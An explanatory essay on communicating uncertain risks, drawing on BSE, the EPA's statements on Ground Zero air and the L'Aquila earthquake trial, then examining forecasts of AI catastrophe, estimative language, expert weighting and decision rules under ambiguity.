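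On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of CJD and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. In all, 178 people in the United Kingdom have died of the new disease.

That is about 1 in 330,000 of the population at the time. The risk to any one person who ate beef did turn out to be remote, and some scientists in the 1990s had feared a far higher toll. But Southwood's group had been judging whether BSE could infect people at all, and it was wrong about that. Because the word "remote" covered both questions, a reader could not tell whether it meant that a few people would certainly die or that there was a small chance of very many deaths.

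### Untested air in Lower Manhattan

The collapse of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 covered Lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. A week later Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) compares that statement with the results the agency had by then.

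| Pollutant in outdoor air | First results available |
|---|---|
| Asbestos | 13 September |
| Benzene | 17 September |
| Mercury | 18 September |
| Lead | 18 or 20 September |
| Cadmium, chromium, manganese and some products of burning | 20 September |
| Dioxin and PCBs (toxic industrial compounds) | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 4 October |

NASA had read too much into a short record, but the EPA had no record for most of these pollutants when Whitman spoke. Her statement rested mainly on asbestos results, which were themselves hard to interpret. The EPA judged air samples against a limit based on how much asbestos had contaminated clean filters in 1987, and dust samples against a limit of 1%, the smallest amount its method could measure. Neither limit marked a safe level, and more than a quarter of the dust samples exceeded 1%. The laboratories could not read 24 of the 69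 air samples collected by 17 September because dust had clogged the filters. Those filters probably came from the dirtiest air, so the readable samples may have made the air look cleaner than it was.

EPA officials later told the inspectors that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults, and not to workers at Ground Zero, the site of the collapse. The press releases generally mentioned only the last of these limits. A parent deciding whether to take a child with asthma back to a dusty apartment could not have told from the word "safe" that it did not cover the child or indoor air. Most safety benchmarks for AI also do not state which risks they leave out.

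The inspectors traced how some of the caveats were removed. A draft press release reported higher asbestos levels in dust on Water Street and expressed concern for people who might return to offices there on Monday 17 September. An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality asked for changes, and the EPA made all of them. The published version dropped the concern about returning workers and quoted another official saying it was safe to go back to work in the financial district. It also described asbestos levels of 2.1% to 3.3% as "slightly above" the 1% limit.

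Whitman's chief of staff told the inspectors that the desire to reopen Wall Street and national security concerns had influenced the early press releases. President Bush's senior environmental adviser defended the White House's role on security grounds, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports*. The EPA replied that such coordination was normal in a disaster, and that it had published its measurements online and answered questions in other ways. The inspectors found no evidence that it had tried to hide data. But publishing a caveat on a website does not help much if few people know about it, and EPA Office of Inspector General's *Survey of Air Quality Information Related to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) found that only about one respondent in ten knew of the site.

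Most New Yorkers who answered surveys were not reassured. In a telephone poll in March 2002, 70% did not believe the government's statements about the air. In the inspectors' postal survey, 61% rated what they had heard about outdoor air low on believability. Only 11.8% of the households that received the postal survey replied, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Even so, few respondents with contaminated homes had them tested or professionally cleaned. People who do not believe they are safe can still neglect a precaution because it is expensive or the instructions are unclear.

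The effect was easier to see among workers at Ground Zero. The director of a laboratory that tested air for one of the construction companies told the inspectors that the company's officials had used the EPA's statement to question his advice that workers wear respirators. He persuaded the company but had trouble persuading the workers. Workers had other reasons not to wear them, since respirators made it hard to talk and rescuers put saving lives first. In early results from a study of rescue and recovery workers, 78% of those sampled had suffered lung ailments.

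The EPA may have been roughly right about the risk to the general public, but it did not have the data to know this on 18 September. More than a year later, a draft evaluation by EPA scientists found that outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed people away from the site after the first few days. Most outside experts the inspectors consulted agreed that outdoor asbestos had not much increased the public's long-term risk.

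### A meeting to calm L'Aquila

In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. An amateur who said he could predict earthquakes added to residents' fears. Most of the tremors had a magnitude of 2.5 or less, but one on 30 March reached 4.1. Physics World reports that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered a meeting of the government's scientific advisers for 31 March. In a phone call that investigators had recorded for another case, Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting was mainly a media operation to calm people.

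EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) reports that the experts at the meeting concluded that nobody could predict earthquakes, that L'Aquila was in one of Italy's most hazardous regions and that the short-term risk of a large earthquake was no greater than before. The government released these conclusions only after the disaster. Residents instead heard from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who told a television interviewer that scientists saw "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy", according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, and it was broadcast afterwards.

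With BSE, officials had shortened what the scientists told them. De Bernardinis gave his message before the scientists had met, and it was wrong as well as incomplete. Each whole step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases

10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 4.1)) ≈ 2,000

times as much as one of magnitude 4.1. A few dozen small tremors could not have discharged the energy of a large earthquake. If anything, seismologists consider a large earthquake slightly more likely during a series of small ones, though still very unlikely on any given day.

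In the early hours of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the town and killed 309 people. Prosecutors said that 29 of them would have gone outside that night if officials had not reassured them. In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

Many scientists abroad saw the L'Aquila case as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, argue that it was about how public officials communicate risk. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk* describes the experts as "snookered" into answering yes or no to whether a large earthquake was coming. Either answer would have misled people, because a large earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule it out.

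On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that prosecutors had shown no clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did, and that their clients were not responsible for De Bernardinis's interview. In November 2014 the court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, clearing him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). A court later cleared Bertolaso.

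The prosecution never settled which event was supposed to have caused the deaths. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* points out that the meeting, the press conference and the interview could not all have had the same effect. 95047.it's *TERREMOTO L'AQUILA, SENTENZA SHOCK* reports that in a later civil case over a building where 29 people died, the judge put 30% of the blame on the victims themselves, because they had gone to sleep despite two tremors that night. One victim's mother answered that everyone had gone back indoors after the first tremors because there was no alarm and nowhere to shelter.

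### Do reassured people take fewer precautions?

In L'Aquila, nobody could observe what the victims would have done without the interview. Medical screening allows a better test because researchers can compare the thousands of people who receive a negative result with similar people who were not screened. A negative result lowers a person's chance of having a disease but does not rule it out.

The ADDITION-Cambridge trial studied English adults at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. Researchers compared people who had tested negative with 964 people at medical practices that did not offer screening. For up to 15 months, they asked both groups about their health, their perceived risk of diabetes and whether they intended to change their habits. Just after the first test, people with negative results rated their risk relative to other people's slightly lower than the unscreened group did, but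 the difference soon disappeared. The researchers found no significant difference in intentions or self-rated health. This is good evidence against a large effect on beliefs, though intentions are only a proxy for behaviour.

A Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening found that people invited to screening improved their lifestyles slightly less than people who were not invited. It randomly assigned people aged 50 to 55 to be invited for screening or to receive no screening, and about 5,900 of them answered questions about their weight, smoking, exercise and diet at the start and 11 years later. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 4 by how many health recommendations they followed. The average rose from 1.43 to 1.58 in the invited group and from 1.49 to 1.67 in the other. After adjustment, the invited group had improved by about 0.05 points less, equivalent to one person in 20 following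 one fewer recommendation.

Three trials of lung cancer screening offer a sharper test, because a clear scan might persuade smokers that they can safely carry on.

| Trial | Quit smoking, with screening | Quit smoking, without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Danish trial, after one year | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial, after two years | 14.5% | 19.1% |
| UK trial, after up to two years | 15% | 10% |

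The NELSON figures are consistent with false reassurance, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted people who had not replied as still smoking. The UK trial suggests the opposite. In that trial, people who needed further investigation after their scans were especially likely to quit, so the effect of alarming results may have outweighed any reassurance from clear ones. Smokers who volunteer for such trials may also be unusually willing to quit.

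It would be more dangerous if people with a negative result ignored symptoms that appeared later. In 2000, Petticrew and colleagues reviewed research on missed cases in screening programmes and found little evidence on how false negative results affected people psychologically. Interviews with patients suggest that some put off seeing a doctor because of an earlier result, but interviews cannot show how often this happens.

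These trials suggest that reassurance usually changes behaviour little, and not always for the worse. They do not rule out a larger effect in L'Aquila. Smoking and diet are hard to change in either direction, whereas some families in L'Aquila were used to leaving their homes after a strong tremor, and an official could discourage that just by saying there was no danger. Reassurance may also have had a larger effect at Ground Zero, where a worker could take off an uncomfortable respirator at any moment.

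### When alarm does the harm

Officials have reason to fear causing needless alarm. In October 1995, British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from about 1 in 7,000 women a year to 2 in 7,000, which is still lower than the risk during pregnancy. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were about 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was accurate, but "doubled" didn't convey how small the risk had been, just as the EPA's use of "safe" didn't convey what the agency had not tested.

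Protective measures can kill people too. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, Japanese officials attributed more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the strain of the evacuation and the years that followed, and one death to radiation. Radiation might have harmed more people without the evacuation, but many of those who died had been rushed out of hospitals and care homes.

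*Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication* applies this reasoning to Italy. It argues that only an evacuation could have saved everyone, that an evacuation would have been irrational, and that the reassurance therefore led people to do the scientifically reasonable thing. Rough arithmetic supports the claim about evacuation. L'Aquila had about 70,000 residents, and the earthquake killed roughly 0.4% of them. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance of such an earthquake on a given night was 1 in 1,000, the average resident's risk of dying that night was about 1 in 230,000, and emptying the town for weeks would have been hard to justify.

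But residents could take a simpler precaution and spend a night in the car after a strong tremor. Someone in a weak building, with a 1 in 5 chance of dying if a large earthquake came, would have faced a risk of 1 in 5,000 that night under the same assumption. Avoiding that risk might have been worth a cold night outside. Households could decide where to sleep even though evacuation was up to the government, and the experts' judgement that the region was among the most hazardous in Italy would have helped them decide.

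Silence would also have been a poor choice. In L'Aquila it would have left the amateur predictor as the main source of forecasts, and in New York people would have had to decide whether to go home without official advice. Nerlich (2012) describes officials as caught between scaremongering and "complacency mongering", because people often expect certainty from them. *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons*, published by Science in the net, quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who thinks scientists should keep speaking in public but plan their words far more carefully.

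On 18 September the EPA could have said that its first asbestos results were encouraging for healthy adults outdoors, that it was still waiting for results on several other pollutants, and that people should avoid stirring up dust indoors. This would have calmed some people without telling everyone they were safe. There is some evidence that such wording helps. In a British experiment with about 1,000 women, Marteau and colleagues (2001) tested two ways of explaining a normal result from a cervical smear, a screening test for cancer. About 70% of the women told that a normal result meant a low risk understood that some risk remained, compared with about half of those told only that the result was normal.

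## Is a guessed number better than no number?

The women in Marteau's experiment learned that their risk of cancer was low, but not how low. Some prominent warnings about AI do include a figure. In November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders warned of losing control of AI and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20% (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Both figures are guesses, so it is unclear how much weight a government should give them.

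### The case against the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. They find no way to justify such a probability for human extinction to a sceptic in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their blog AI as Normal Technology.

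An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as a reference class for AI, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for a lack of cases, but there is no theory of AI comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Although nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, scientists know how the frequency of impacts falls with their size, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones.

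That leaves personal judgement, which varies greatly from person to person. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
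| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation about how a catastrophe might happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks, even from a good record on other questions. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better by one common scoring rule, and about a trillion by another.

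This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on scoring all the forecasts together. Someone could instead look only at the events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1%. If their true probability was one in a million, probably none of about 300 independent events would occur, which by the rule of three is enough to cast doubt on the 1%. If the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1%, casting doubt on it would take about 2,000 events. But the lack of a reference class remains a problem, since someone good at forecasting rare bank failures may be no good at forecasting AI.

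Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, such as companies that want to release AI models openly. They examine only reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That seems one-sided, because a government that allows the risk also owes an explanation to the people who might die in a catastrophe and have not agreed to that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

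Narayanan and Kapoor do consider some forecasts useful, such as those of test scores and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. They want governments to choose policies that make sense for a range of estimates and would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and plan to track it with long, open-ended tasks. In their first such test, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. They also want society to become more resilient to harms nobody foresaw. In a guide on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast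 this approach with "the false comfort of prediction".

Narayanan does not rule out all restrictions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless there is a break, such as AI improving itself. In a separate post, he calls fully autonomous self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. Regulators could in principle observe whether people still take part in improving AI, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

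Governments that invest in resilience still have to judge probabilities. Money spent protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hackers cannot also go toward preparing for an engineered virus, so officials dividing the budget need some view of which danger is more likely.

### What "serious possibility" meant

Officials who avoid numbers usually describe probabilities in words, and words can hide disagreement. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalls an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds this meant, Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

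Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance, and they had worked on the text together without noticing the difference. Kent's questioning was informal, but a later survey of intelligence staff, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed about the meaning of "probable" and a few similar terms but disagreed about many others.

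The same confusion affected the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied each phrase to a range. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision and warned that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent thought that where the evidence was too thin for odds, an analyst should write only that something was "possible", with no adjective. For such cases, his position was close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

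People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. It can also be unclear what conditions an estimate assumes. Christiano's 50% estimate is conditional on people building AI as fast as they can, so he could consistently give a much lower one for a world that takes precautions. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is usually quoted without any such condition. Two people who both answer 10% may disagree completely if one assumes strict regulation and the other assumes none.

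### What rounding costs

An advantage of numbers is that people can score them later. A common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts shows how accurate someone is.

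In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used the Brier score to test whether precise forecasts contain more information than vague ones. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions in world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and measured how much the scores rose.

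| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in "we judge that it will" or "will not" | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three, as in low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven that US intelligence agencies recommend | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are high partly because their original errors were small. For everyone else, seven categories preserved nearly all the accuracy, so a short list of well-defined phrases may be almost as good as numerical probabilities. But the calculation assumes that readers know what each phrase means. Kent's colleagues did not, so vague language probably loses more accuracy in practice.

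These results do not show that anyone can put a precise figure on an AI catastrophe. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and they could practise on other questions in the tournament. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although a government might respond very differently to the two forecasts.

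A guessed number can also be worse than "don't know". Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 countries. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

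The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they considered likelier were true more often, but they were far too certain. They showed a similar bias when they answered in words, so avoiding numbers would not have removed it. Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The training clearly helped, although 0.274 is still worse than 0.250. These were quick answers to a survey, and officials might do better with time to study a question.

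### The number behind a decision

Anyone who decides whether to take a precaution acts as if the danger has a certain probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. On average it is worth buying if

*p* > *C*/*L*,

where *p* is the probability of the loss without the safeguard. If the safeguard costs $100 million and the loss would be $10 billion, the break-even probability is 1%. A company that declines to buy it is acting as if the probability is below 1%.

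This is a good argument for working out the break-even figure, but it does not show that anyone needs a precise estimate of the probability. If every serious estimate lies between 3% and 20%, the company should buy the safeguard and has no need to debate the probability further. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the decision depends on which is right. The break-even figure is also uncertain, because people have to guess the size of the loss and how well the safeguard would work. If the safeguard would prevent only half of such losses, the figure doubles from 1% to 2%.

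For extinction, the calculation of average losses depends on the least trustworthy estimates. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an average loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance is an average loss of 800,000. Either could justify enormous spending, so a made-up probability can seem to justify almost any policy. Governments do not have to choose by average losses alone, and some decision rules work with a range of probabilities.

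### Will the public trust an uncertain number?

Officials might accept all this and still hesitate to publish a rough figure, because they fear that admitting doubt would make the public trust them less. The officials who dropped the caveats about BSE had a similar fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether this fear is justified.

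In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

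| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a warning in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning reduced trust in the number with an effect size of 0.75 and trust in the source with an effect size of 0.28, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. For the range, the effects were 0.17 and 0.02, and neither was statistically significant. In a second experiment, on unemployment alone, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number and the range did not. This time neither reduced trust in the source.

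The second experiment also varied the width of the range, but people who saw a range four times as wide did not consider the number significantly more uncertain. A range may therefore preserve trust partly because readers don't take in how wide it is. An official who wants readers to understand the width should explain it.

The unemployment range was only about 5% either side of the estimate. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a much wider one in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for Covid-19. Adding that the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Merely mentioning that there was uncertainty could reduce trust in both. In a further study of 2,309 people in the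 UK, adding a range to forecasts of deaths also had a minimal effect.

Officials therefore have little reason to hide a range that they can support with evidence. It is less clear how people would respond to an estimate of extinction risk that runs from near zero to 12%. The ranges in these experiments also came from data, whereas a range around a guess is itself a guess, and might make the original guess look more scientific than it is.

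### Weighting experts by what they know

One way to improve guesses is to combine many people's forecasts, giving more weight to people who have forecast well before. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that weighted averages can extract useful information from a crowd, and that some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others. But averaging cannot remove a bias that most forecasters share, and many experts have no forecasting record on which to base a weight.

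Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a method that gives experts a track record on the spot. The organisers write questions, usually ten or more, about the experts' field. The organisers know the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.

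The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth in the bottom band about once, in each of the two middle bands about nine times and in the top band about once. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of true answers that fell in band *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the share that should have. The organisers calculate

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

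which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. They multiply *I* by twice the number of questions and look up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). This gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is the expert's calibration score.

An expert could get a high calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are, with narrower ranges scoring higher. The organisers multiply the two scores, give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and scale the remaining products into weights that add up to 100%. Here is an invented example with a cut-off of 0.05.

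| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Carl | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 0% |

Carl gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them 8 times out of 20, when about 2 would be expected. Ben was slightly less well calibrated than Ana but much more informative. The organisers now ask all three about the danger itself. If Ana puts its probability at 20%, Ben at 4% and Carl at 60%, the weighted answer is about 11%, while a simple average would be 28%.

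The weights can be unreliable when there are few questions. With ten questions and the same proportions, Carl's calibration score would have been about 0.10, enough to pass the cut-off. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 past studies, using some of the known questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. On a measure that combined calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, but calibration on the test questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

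### The Montserrat volcano

Cooke's method had a long trial on Montserrat, a small British island in the Caribbean. The Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt there in July 1995, and scientists from several countries came to advise the authorities. The governor needed to know which areas to evacuate, but the scientists did not always agree, so Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in volcanic and earthquake risk, introduced the method to combine their opinions.

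The scientists answered test questions and then estimated the probabilities of events over the coming months, such as part of the lava dome collapsing and sending hot gas and rock down a certain valley. Analysts combined these estimates with models of how far the flows would travel and population counts for each area. They then calculated the chance of various numbers of deaths and the yearly risk to a person living in each zone. Officials could compare that yearly risk with more familiar risks and see how much an evacuation would reduce it.

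Good estimates could not protect people who stayed in dangerous areas. On 25 June 1997, flows from the volcano killed 19 people inside the zone the authorities had closed. Some had gone back to tend crops or animals. The advisers kept using the method for more than fifteen years, repeating their assessment at intervals as the eruption went on.

The scientists on Montserrat had advantages that experts on AI lack. They had seen many other volcanoes, and they soon learned what happened because most of their forecasts covered a year or less. Experts on AI could still use the method for questions that have precedents and quick answers. Before asking 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, Anthropic could have asked them how often the model would finish each of 20 tasks that it had already attempted. Staff who were badly overconfident about those tasks would then have had little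 or no influence on the result. Suitable test questions about extinction are hard to find, because people who are good at predicting whether a model will finish a task may not be good at predicting extinction.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts can also say how good the evidence behind a probability is, and intelligence agencies call this confidence. As Friedman and colleagues explain, most people would say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election might also give each one a 50% chance, but with low confidence.

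The difference between a guessed probability and a measured one matters most when a decision-maker can wait for more evidence. Suppose a 10% estimate comes from 100 similar cases, of which 10 went badly. If one more goes badly, the estimate becomes 11 in 101, or about 11%. If the 10% is instead a guess that deserves only as much weight as 10 cases, one of which went badly, another bad case raises it to 2 in 11, or about 18%. Someone who can wait a month therefore has much more to gain from new evidence if the estimate is a guess, though someone who must make a final choice today might treat the two estimates alike.

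Friedman and Zeckhauser, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on poor evidence and that reasonable opinion about the risk varies widely. A report that gave all three parts separately would let readers see that an estimate of 3% rests on weak evidence, and whether research planned for the next year could change it much.

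People often confuse confidence with probability. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies reported that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgement and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report explained a separate set of words for probability but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in its main judgements. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely to be true or only thought the evidence was weaker.

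Confidence is also harder to score than probability, because no event can show that "moderate confidence" was wrong. Analysts could make confidence easier to score by forecasting how much their estimates will change. They might say they expect their 10% estimate to stay between 5% and 20% after the next round of tests. If their later estimates kept falling outside such ranges, they would know they had been too confident.

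## Which decision rule suits an estimate nobody trusts?

Even careful forecasters can give a company very different estimates of the same risk. Suppose a company must either release a new AI model now or spend ten weeks finishing a safeguard that would prevent a particular harm. The delay would cost $10 million, and the harm would cost $300 million. Some advisers put the probability of the harm without the safeguard at 0.1%, others put it at 5%, and nobody can show who is right.

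By the break-even formula, the delay is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1/30, or about 3.3%. One guess is above that figure and the other is below it. Multiplying each guess by 30 gives the average loss from going ahead.

| | Average loss if the probability is 0.1% | Average loss if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 |

Going ahead is better in one column and delaying in the other, so the company needs a rule for choosing without knowing which column applies.

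### Expected value

Under the expected value rule, a decision-maker weights each possible loss by its probability and chooses the option with the lowest total. If the company has no reason to trust either group of advisers more, it might give each guess a weight of one half. Going ahead then has an expected loss of (0.03 + 1.5)/2 = 0.765, which is less than 1, so the company goes ahead.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known argument for this rule. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected value for some set of probabilities. But the proof does not show which probabilities to use. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* objects that a theory of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. Under this rule, the company acts on the 2.55% average of the two guesses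 exactly as it would on a 2.55% measured in thousands of similar releases.

In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson says the most influential objection to equal weights is that they depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the advisers who say 0.1% give two explanations, that the model can't do the harm and that it can but won't. If the company weights the three possibilities equally, the average loss from going ahead falls from 0.765 to 0.52. The decision stays the same, but if the loss from the harm were 50, the new weights would change the decision from delay to release even though nobody had learned anything about the model.

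### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), set out a rule for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. They value an option *f* at

min E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)], taken over every *P* in *C*,

where *C* contains all the probability distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously and *u* measures how good an outcome is. The decision-maker works out each option's expected value under every distribution in *C*, keeps only the lowest result, and chooses the option whose lowest result is best. In the example, the worst average loss is 1.5 for going ahead and 1 for delaying, so the company delays.

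The rule can explain a common preference that expected value cannot. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No single probability fits both choices, because red and black in the second urn can't both be less likely than 50%. Someone who judges each bet by the worst possible mixture for that bet would make both choices.

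The main objection is that the rule's choice depends entirely on extreme estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that the rule ignores how an option does under moderate probabilities. In the example, the lower guess has no influence. The company would delay whether it was 0.1% or 3%, but would go ahead if the higher guess fell from 5% to 3%. A single alarmed adviser could therefore set the policy. To prevent this, the company has to decide which advisers to take seriously, which is itself a rough judgement about probability.

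### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the option that would have been best. If the probability is 5%, the loss is 1.5 from going ahead and 1 from delaying, so going ahead has a regret of 0.5. If it is 0.1%, the loss is 0.03 from going ahead and 1 from delaying, so delaying has a regret of 0.97. Under the minimax regret rule, from Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the company chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is to go ahead.

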